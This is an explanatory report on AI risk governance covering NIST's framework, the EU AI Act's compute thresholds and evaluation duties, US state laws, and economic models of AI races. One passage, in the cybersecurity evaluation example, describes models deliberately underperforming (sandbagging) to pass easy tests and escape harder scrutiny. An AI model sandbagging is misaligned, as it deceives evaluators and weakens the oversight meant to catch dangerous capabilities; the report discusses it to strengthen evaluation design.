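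The company could still document its tolerance and show that the remaining risk was within it, as the framework recommends. But with 20,000 applicants a year, its test results would now be compatible with up to 100 wrongful rankings instead of 20. People could disagree about whether the new tolerance is "reasonable", and nobody is responsible for deciding.

A company that applies the framework conscientiously would at least have both tolerances in writing and an executive responsible for the change, which might make its managers reconsider. The framework doesn't require the company to show these records to anyone. US law against discrimination in hiring applies whatever tolerance the company chooses, and an applicant who sued might obtain the documents. That prospect could encourage the company to test better, but also to write less down.

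NIST acknowledges that risk management depends on accountability, culture and incentives, and that using the framework will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives". Because the framework is voluntary, each firm in an AI race must decide whether to spend the extra ten weeks without knowing if its rivals will be equally careful.

### How profiles adapt the framework

Profiles adapt the NIST framework to a particular setting. They are meant to help with questions that a general method does little to answer, such as which CVs to test. NIST gives hiring as an example of a use-case profile, while a cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models.

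An organisation can also use profiles to plan improvements. The ranking tool's maker might write a current profile that records one bias test before release and a target profile with a bias test every month, then compare the two to see what to work on. However, the company writes both profiles and decides how quickly to reach the target, and NIST does not prescribe a template.

The chatbot's maker could use the Generative AI Profile, which NIST released in July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and other content. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that the profile identifies twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST's online overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*, explains that the actions should fit an organisation's own goals and priorities. A small software company could reasonably ignore most of them, but a company in a hurry could also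 ignore them just to save time.

NIST is planning a more demanding profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed the profile in April 2026 to address the sector's need for rigorous testing, predictable behaviour and systems that fail safely. One of its examples is a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems and a controller that brings it to a safe state when something goes wrong.

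The profile would also help infrastructure operators tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. That could affect competition between suppliers even though the profile would be voluntary. If a power company refuses to buy a monitoring system without evidence of how it behaves when a sensor fails, a supplier that skips those tests loses the sale. This works only if the buyer knows what evidence to ask for and cares what it shows. An employer choosing a tool to rank job applicants may care less, because it rarely learns which applicants the tool wrongly overlooked.

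NIST has come closer to fixed levels in its work on cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, adapts NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to the consultancy KPMG, the draft proposes a priority level from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each security consideration. These levels rank security considerations rather than AI systems, and organisations may still raise or lower them according to their needs and risk tolerance.

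### The revision of the framework

NIST had planned to formally review the framework by 2028, but it reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction clearly covers the 2023 text's category of outcomes on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, which is under Govern. The outcome on evaluating fairness and bias, which matters most for the ranking tool, is under Measure and does not use those words.

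On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the new name does not limit the framework to extremely capable systems. The four functions are still Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

For the ranking tool, who sets the tolerance matters more than the change of name. A hurried firm would have less room to cut its testing if a final version set numerical limits for particular uses, or required an independent person to approve any loosening of a tolerance during development. Such limits would be hard to write for every industry and would fit better in a profile for hiring.

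### How voluntary guidance gains force

Other organisations can give the framework some of the force it lacks. Dhiman observes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. A company that wants to sell to such a buyer may have to follow the framework even though no law requires it. Such support can also be withdrawn, as when the government rescinded a 2023 federal executive order promoting the framework in January 2025.

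State law can reward companies for using the NIST framework. Colorado's original AI Act let a company accused of violating it cite its use of the framework as a basis for an affirmative defence, which could help it avoid liability. This gave companies a reason to follow the framework and keep proof that they had. But such a defence has a weakness if a company can choose a loose risk tolerance and then show that it kept to it. To prevent this, a court would have to ask whether the tolerance itself was reasonable. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on the original provision.

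Regulators can also set their own risk tiers and inspect organisations, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, has done for AI in banking. OCC (2026) gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, with illustrative risk tiers and sections on testing, internal audit and independent challenge. It is separate from NIST's framework and covers customer service as well as credit decisions. An examiner could therefore ask a bank how it tested its chatbot, while a shoe shop with the same chatbot would have no such examiner. The EU AI Act generally puts both chatbots in the same tier.

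NIST offers no certificate of its own, so a company that wants outside confirmation of its risk management can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Dhiman notes that certification typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. These audits could make it harder for a company to abandon its procedures when a rival announces a launch. But the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well a particular product performs. A buyer who wants to know how often the ranking tool is unfair would still need its test results.

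### Comparison with the EU AI Act

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tier | Legislators write the categories; the provider usually applies them to its own system, and authorities can overrule it | The organisation sets its own priorities; there are no fixed tiers |
| What goes into a tier | AI systems, mainly according to their intended purpose | No tiers, but the organisation ranks systems and their risks in context |
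| What a higher tier changes | The provider's and deployer's legal duties | How much attention and resources the organisation should devote to the risk |
| Who verifies | The provider for most listed high-risk uses, a notified body for some systems; authorities can investigate after release | The organisation, with outside assessors if it chooses |
| What happens on failure | Authorities can order corrections or withdrawal and impose fines | The organisation should respond and, if the risk is unacceptable, stop; the framework carries no penalty |

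For the ranking tool, the two approaches are more alike than the table suggests. Under both, its maker can normally release it without an outside check and choose its own acceptable failure rate. The main difference is that the EU's high-risk duties will also bind the company's rivals, and an authority will be able to demand the records. Those duties do not start until December 2027, so for now a European maker of ranking tools has almost as much freedom under the Act as an American one under the framework.

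NIST's approach has an advantage for products that spread to more users. A company following the framework should keep reassessing its risks as the use of a system changes, whereas the EU tier stays the same. If the chatbot's maker did this well, it would test more as the chatbot spread to thousands of shops. However, such rapid growth might also make the company feel too busy to reassess the risks.

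### Whether the framework reduces harm

When NIST published the framework, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged organisations to assess their own results in the meantime. It expected users to benefit from better documentation, explicit decisions about whether to release a system, and a culture that takes risk more seriously. These are mostly improvements in how a company works. They could make the ranking tool fairer, but a company could also follow the procedures and release the tool unchanged.

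A direct test would compare the rate of wrongful rankings at companies that adopted the framework with the rate at similar companies that did not. But companies that were already careful might be more likely to adopt it, so their tools could be fairer for other reasons. Counting reported incidents would not solve this, because a company that starts looking for unfair rankings will find more of them, even if its tool is improving. A more convincing study would have independent testers run the same CVs through each company's tool before and after adoption, and compare the changes with those at companies that had not adopted the framework.

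## How testing is scaled for general-purpose AI models

The EU's list of high-risk uses works for the ranking tool because the tool has only one use. A large language model can rank job applicants, answer a shop's customers, write software and explain how a virus spreads, and its developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with it. Classifying such models by their most dangerous possible use would make nearly every model high-risk, while classifying them by their most common use would count a model as harmless if it helped millions of people with emails and a few with weapons.

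The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which depend on a model's capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service explains. Both sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a company builds its ranking tool on another firm's model, the company has the high-risk duties for the tool and the other firm has duties for the model. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm that is specific to such models and can spread through the products built on them.

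### Computing power as the dividing line

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is a hundred times lower, at 10²³ operations for a model that can generate language, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

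A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold, although the two versions would be almost equally capable.

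*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a way to find the models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A study for the Commission with the same main title, by Erben, Negele and colleagues including Heim (2025), adds that compute tracks cost, so the duties fall on the firms with the most resources. Early measurement is especially useful because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts, when it can still plan the tests. Benchmark scores are available only once the model exists and there is commercial pressure to release it.

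Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Erben and colleagues point to models that give better answers by computing for longer when they respond. Algorithmic improvements also keep producing more capability from less compute. The AI developer Cohere, which has an interest in where regulators set compute thresholds, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

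These are good reasons not to judge a model's danger by its compute alone, but they matter less if compute only determines which developers a regulator looks at first. The Act allows corrections in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*.

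The threshold may also cover too many models. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. The AI Office would then have less time for each model unless it hired many more people. Erben and colleagues recommend aiming the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission has put the threshold under review, but the legal text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

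### Staying just below the threshold

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The developer in the example could train on a trillion fewer tokens and avoid the duty to evaluate its model for systemic risk, with almost no loss in quality.

According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, a model's training total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The Commission's guidelines also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the small model still counts as general-purpose if the large one did, however little compute the distillation took.

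Competition should discourage the biggest developers from keeping their best models' training compute under 10²⁵ FLOP, since they would fall behind their rivals. A smaller developer whose model would slightly exceed the threshold would be more tempted to stay below it. The Commission could still designate that model as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to identify it.

### Counting users

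The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the types of input and output. The criteria also include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

Annex XIII also covers exposure, which is not a factor in the Act's tiers for products. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there, such as shops using it to run their chatbots, have access to it. It must also consider the number of registered end-users (quoted in Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*). The presumption is only one factor in the Commission's decision about whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

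Röttger and colleagues argue that a widely used model can do large-scale harm without being especially capable. A slight political bias hardly matters in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already but are probably less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models.

Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering a model report how many people use it each month. Counting users is difficult because one software company may connect to a model and then serve thousands of shops. They would therefore collect figures from the companies that run the user interfaces as well as from those that sell access to the model. Downloads and press coverage can't replace these figures because they measure popularity rather than use.

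A threshold based on the number of users would cover more developers and could distract regulators from the most dangerous capabilities. It would help only if the duties it imposed suited the harm. For example, testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does not protect a customer from a wrong answer about returning shoes.

### What the systemic-risk tier adds

Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that they must also document the model, including how they tested it and what they found, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. This requirement does not oblige them to run any particular safety test, so a developer that tested very little can meet it by accurately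 describing what it did.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but enforcement started a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that cuts its testing to beat a rival therefore risks an outside evaluation of its model.

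### How the Code of Practice varies the amount of evaluation

Article 55 does not set an amount of testing. The Code of Practice, which includes the Safety and Security chapter, partly fills this gap for developers that choose to sign it. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance, but only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's research service found that the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

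Throughout a model's life, signatories run light, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, such as set amounts of training compute. If the results are worrying, they assess the model more broadly or deeply. Before release, they must carry out a full assessment covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

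In a full assessment, testers must try as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, a period that a firm racing its competitors would like to shorten. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. If a developer cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

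There is a lighter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must show, separately for each risk, that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

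The developer then no longer needs outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. This saves effort on cheaper or slightly revised versions of known models, but a much more capable new model would not qualify.

The route has two weaknesses. First, an older model released before the Code can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the developer understands it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, the route mostly removes outside scrutiny, so whether anyone independent checks the new model depends on the developer's own judgement that the two models are alike. However, the developer must justify that judgement to the AI Office, and if the older model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another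 reference or complete the checks it skipped.

### When an evaluation is proportionate

The Code still leaves a regulator to decide how much testing it can reasonably demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a policy article in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) turn the legal principle of proportionality into a method for deciding this. Several of them work for the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They compare evaluations by effectiveness, meaning how much information each one gives about a risk, and by burden, which includes the money, time and computing power each one takes and how far it intrudes on the developer's business.

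An evaluation is suitable if it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. It should resemble real conditions, be specific to the risk, follow sound measurement practice and detect meaningful differences between models, which a test that every model passes does not do.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one is at least as effective. Suppose one test takes ten days and measures a risk well, while another takes fifteen days and measures it less well. The regulator should never require the second. Removing all such inferior options leaves the Pareto frontier, on which getting more information always takes more effort.

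The last step is balancing, which means choosing a point on that frontier. Required effort should rise with the likelihood and severity of harm, and with uncertainty about either. Early signs of risk, such as the training data or the number of potential users, can guide the choice before results exist. The regulator should also consider the developer's size and how much its constraints are "self-inflicted".

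That last consideration could matter a great deal when developers are racing to release models. A developer that has promised a launch in two weeks might call a four-week evaluation excessive, even though it chose the date itself. Mougan and colleagues do not discuss whether a deadline forced by a rival would count as self-inflicted. If regulators accepted such a deadline as a burden, they would require less testing when competition was most intense.

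The method does not specify how many tests to run. Evaluations can be effective in different ways, and one may be more realistic while another is more precise. Mougan and colleagues accept that someone must judge which differences matter, and they list the minimum level of information as an open research question.

### A cybersecurity example

Mougan and colleagues apply the method to one danger, that of a criminal using a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three sets of tests that all give the model repeated attempts in a controlled environment.

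HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and easiest of the three. It uses software with deliberately planted flaws and shows the model the relevant pieces of code, a hint that a real attacker would not have. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, so it can distinguish a model that finds a flaw but cannot exploit it from one that makes no progress. However, its several connected systems take more work to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the most statistically reliable results, but it apparently costs the most.

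Each of the three benchmarks provides a level of information that neither of the others can match with less effort. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first, BountyBench if there are signs of higher risk, and CyberGym if it needs still more confidence.

The order works because the easy test is informative in one direction. A model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown where to look is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. A model that succeeds may have needed the hint. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are truly dangerous, that 95% of those succeed at the easy test, and that 40% of the harmless ones do too:

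| | Fail the easy test | Succeed at the easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 5 | 95 |
| Harmless models | 540 | 360 |
| Share that are dangerous | 0.9% | 21% |

Before the test, a given model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. That chance drops below 1% if the model fails but rises only to 21% if it succeeds, so nearly four in five of the models that succeed are harmless. The regulator can spare 545 developers the expensive tests and concentrate on the other 455.

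This approach saves work but misses the five dangerous models that fail, and careless testing would miss more. A developer saves weeks of work if its model fails, so it has little reason to help the model do its best, for example by giving it good tools and enough attempts. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If 30% of the dangerous models failed for such reasons, the regulator would miss 30 instead of five, and the chance that a failing model was dangerous would rise to 5%.

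Mougan and colleagues would treat a model's failure on an easy test as reassuring only if it is convincing and unambiguous. Otherwise, they would continue to harder tests until the evaluators are confident enough. The Code goes further and requires the full assessment before release to include serious attempts to bring out a model's abilities and prevent sandbagging, whatever the earlier light tests showed. A regulator could also give the hard test to a random tenth of the models that failed the easy one. If 30 of 570 such models were dangerous, the sample would include about three of them on average, enough to suggest that the easy test was missing dangerous models.

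The easy test is less useful for the strongest models. If nearly all of them succeed at it, nearly all will still need the harder tests, so the regulator might as well start with BountyBench or CyberGym.

### Tiers that developers set for themselves

Many of the largest developers had written their own tiers before the Code existed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies METR studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. Under such policies, a developer tests whether its model is approaching a threshold and strengthens safeguards if the model reaches it.

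These tiers track a model's capabilities more closely than a compute threshold does, but developers choose both the tier thresholds and the tests. The Code limits that choice by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. Judging whether developers have kept to their tiers when a rival was ahead requires looking at their past conduct.

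### The thresholds in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to bring its thresholds close to California's and set its start date to 1 January 2027.

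| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ operations and able to generate language | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumption of high market impact, which the Commission weighs in a designation |
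| California | 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Similar duties |

California's law relies mainly on public disclosure. It does not prescribe how many tests a developer must run or how long they should take, so a company under competitive pressure can shorten its evaluations as long as it follows its published framework. The company may also revise that framework if it explains why. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is less than a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in each day. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a company that could launch a week earlier by skipping a check.

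## What economic models predict about competition and safety effort

A firm that could launch a week earlier by skipping a check has to weigh the value of that week against the harm the check might prevent. Economists can work out how a profit-seeking firm would decide, given assumptions about its rivals, customers and liability. Most models of AI races predict that competition lowers safety effort, but under some assumptions competition raises it.

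### One firm under time pressure

The effect of a deadline is easiest to see with a single firm. The example below uses made-up numbers and does not come from a published study.

A firm chooses how many weeks, *s*, to test a product before release. Without any testing, it expects to lose *A* dollars from failures, through refunds, lawsuits and departing customers. Testing shrinks that loss to *A*·e^(−*ks*), where *k* measures how quickly the tests find problems. With *k* = 0.5, each week removes about 39% of the loss that remains. A week of testing costs *c* in staff and computing, plus the delay cost *d*. The firm therefore minimises

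total cost = *A*·e^(−*ks*) + (*c* + *d*)·*s*

It should stop when a little more testing would prevent only as much loss as the extra time costs, which happens when *kA*·e^(−*ks*) = *c* + *d*. Solving for *s* gives

*s*\* = (1/*k*) · ln(*kA* / (*c* + *d*))

If *kA* is no bigger than *c* + *d*, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so the firm does none.

Suppose a week of testing costs $20,000. Then a rival appears, and every week of delay costs the firm another $60,000 in lost business.

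| | Chatbot (*A* = $200,000) | Ranking tool (*A* = $20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without a rival | 3.2 weeks | 12.4 weeks |
| Testing with a rival | 0.4 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| Reduction | 2.8 weeks (86%) | 2.8 weeks (22%) |
| Expected loss left without a rival | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss left with a rival | $160,000 | $160,000 |

Both products lose 2.8 weeks of testing, because the cost of a week has risen fourfold and *A* cancels out of the difference. That is nearly all of the chatbot's testing and about a fifth of the ranking tool's. The extra expected loss is $120,000 for each, so the percentage cut in testing is a poor measure of the added damage. The firm saves about $55,000 on testing each product. If the business it would lose by waiting would have gone to the rival, society is about $65,000 worse off per product.

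When stronger competitive pressure raises the cost of delay to $180,000 a week, the chatbot gets no testing, and its expected loss cannot rise above the original $200,000. The ranking tool still gets 7.8 weeks of testing, but its expected loss reaches $400,000. Competition can add only a limited amount to the expected loss from a product that can do little harm, although there may be many more such products.

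### When a product spreads, or other people bear the harm

The damage in the table is equal only because both products have the same delay cost. That cost may well grow with exposure, because each week of delay postpones sales to every customer.

Suppose the chatbot gains a hundred times as many users and its expected loss without testing rises to $20 million. If a week of delay still cost $60,000, its maker would test for 9.7 weeks. If the cost of a week's delay also rises a hundredfold, to $6 million, the maker tests for one week and leaves an expected loss of about $12 million. As the chatbot gains more users after that, testing never takes much longer than a week, but the harm keeps growing with the number of users.

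The calculation also assumed that the firm pays for every failure. If it bears only a quarter of the harm, it behaves as if *A* were a quarter as large. The chatbot's maker then tests for 0.4 weeks without a rival and not at all with one. The ranking tool's testing falls from 9.7 weeks to 6.9. When everyone's losses are counted, the race now adds $40,000 of expected harm for the chatbot and $480,000 for the ranking tool, even though only the chatbot has lost all its testing. The ranking tool's maker may bear less than a quarter of the harm, since rejected applicants bear most of the loss from a wrongful ranking.

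A binding minimum testing period would also remove most of the cost of delay within that period. If the law required every firm to test for at least three weeks, no firm would lose customers to a faster rival during those weeks. A firm that tested for longer would face the cost of delay again.

### The first race models

The illustration assumes a delay cost. A race model explains where that cost comes from by making each firm's best choice depend on what the others do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work on AI with *Racing to the precipice* (2016). According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, they argued that intense competition would push firms or states to give up safety for speed.

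*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out a model of this type. Each firm has a capability, meaning how fast it could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Precautions slow development, but an unsafe system may cause a disaster once the race ends. A firm that cuts safety is more likely to win, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. How much firms cut safety depends partly on enmity, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's term for how much a firm would hate to see a rival win. Greater enmity gives a firm less reason to hold back for fear of a disaster.

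The size of a firm's lead also affects how much effort it can put into safety and still win. Suppose a firm's speed is its capability minus its safety effort. A leader with a capability of 10 can put almost 1 unit into safety and still beat a rival with a capability of 9 that makes no safety effort. If the rival's capability were 5, the leader could put in almost 5. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied states that compete to build a dangerous military technology and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance has a large effect on who wins.

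### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a repeated game. Other researchers have since had volunteers play a version of it. Two firms need *W* rounds of development to win a prize *B*. A firm that follows safety procedures pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. A firm that ignores them pays nothing and moves at speed *s* > 1 (here *s* is speed, not weeks of testing), but it has a probability *p*_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

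In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way, so the smaller payments hardly matter. The average payoffs per round are then roughly:

- *B*/2*W* for each firm if both are safe, because they finish together and share the prize;
- (1 − *p*_r)·*sB*/2*W* for each if both are unsafe, because they finish sooner but may lose everything;
- (1 − *p*_r)·*sB*/*W* for an unsafe firm against a safe one, which gets almost nothing.

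With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.6, the firm in the left-hand column earns:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | About 0 |
| Firm is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by being unsafe. When both reason this way, each gets 30 instead of 50.

Safety is better for the two firms together when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*_r), or *p*_r > 1 − 1/*s*. To predict what firms would do, Han and colleagues simulated a population in which firms tend to copy others that earn more. Safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour if it earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Comparing the sums of the two payoff rows gives the condition 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*_r), or *p*_r > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

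For a speed advantage of 1.5, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78:

| Disaster probability | Better for the firms | What firms end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

A rule that enforces safety makes the firms better off only in the middle band. Above that band the rule is unnecessary, and below it the rule lowers welfare as the model measures it, because the benefit of finishing in two-thirds of the time outweighs the harm from disasters.

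Under these payoffs, the middle band contains two different problems. In the lower part, up to a disaster probability of 0.67, a firm gains by neglecting safety when its rival is safe, so a promise to be safe is worthless without enforcement. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a firm would rather be safe if it knew its rival would be, so reliable information about the rival might be enough.

Punishment does little to deter unsafe firms in a short race. In the model, an unsafe firm that is caught loses its income for that round, which is at most 4 when the prize is 10,000. California's maximum fine is similarly small, at $1 million for companies with revenue above $500 million.

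More competitors make the problem worse because an unsafe firm is more likely to win. The middle band therefore widens, and the band in which firms choose safety on their own disappears.

In a very long race, by contrast, most firms choose safety because the prize is so distant that they care mainly about the income from each round. Han and colleagues find that, for some combinations of low risk and monitoring, firms are so cautious that weaker monitoring would raise their welfare. A race to build the first superhuman AI might resemble the short race, while a software company that expects to sell ranking tools for the next twenty years is closer to the long one.

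The pattern of competition can matter as much as the number of firms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020) ran the same game on networks where each firm competes only with its neighbours. The results barely changed when every firm had the same number of competitors, but unsafe development became much less common when a few firms competed with many others and most competed with only a few. If real firms copy successful competitors the way simulated ones do, a regulator might therefore influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms.

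### Adding harm to outsiders

The low-risk band's apparent case against checking low-risk products depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the average payoff of the racers, which excludes people outside the race, such as job applicants. They also examined disasters that spread to other racers and found the same bands for short races.

They are easy to add. Suppose that for every dollar of gains a firm loses in a disaster, outsiders lose *x* dollars. Safety is then better for everyone together when

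*p*_r > (1 − 1/*s*) / (1 + *x*)

If outsiders lose as much as the firm, the lower limit drops from 0.33 to 0.17. If they lose nine times as much, it drops to 0.03. The upper limit stays at 0.78 because the firms' own incentives have not changed. A rule now helps in almost the whole range where it had seemed harmful.

Outsiders can also gain from speed. A medical system released a year earlier may save lives, and counting those benefits would push the lower limit back up. Which effect is larger depends on the product.

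A deeper problem is that the model uses *p*_r to represent both the danger of unsafe development and the risk that deters firms from it. A tool that unfairly ranks thousands of applicants can do great harm while its maker faces almost no deterrent, because few applicants find out and the maker may never suffer a disaster.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

A disaster caused by the most powerful systems could hurt everyone, including the firms that lost the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this shared risk may not make firms more careful. If a firm would suffer the same catastrophe whether or not it races, the harm doesn't affect which option is better for it.

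*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and catastrophe is more likely.

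When the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though they now expect to lose from reaching AGI. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the winner gains 100 from success, every firm loses 300 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30%. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 from building AGI, so it would not build it. If a rival will build it regardless, the firm expects −90 from staying out and 0.7 × 50 − 90 = −55 from joining with an even chance of winning. It therefore joins, although both firms would prefer that neither raced.

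In this example, the firm gains from joining because its entry does not make a disaster more likely. If the extra competition raised the chance of disaster to 40%, the firm would expect 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 300 = −90 from joining, which is no better than staying out. The argument that "someone will build it anyway" therefore depends on the newcomer adding little danger, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that more firms make the race riskier. Each firm may still join if the danger it adds falls mostly on others.

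An article about the model (UChicago Harris, 2026) explains its policy implications. Giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few of them, because they can then invest in both safety and speed. In a crowded field, the same resources make a disaster more likely. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down, which may leave them all better off. Common rules could have the same effect, so a company that asks for regulation while racing may be sincere.

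In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about one firm acting alone. In that model, rivals only partly match a cautious lab's slowdown, and the benefit is much smaller than if the same rule bound everyone.

Gan separates two reasons why labs race. A lab wants to win the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main example, three labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule set the same research pace for all three, the transition would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%. Competition for the prize accounts for roughly 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if the starting probability is 25%.

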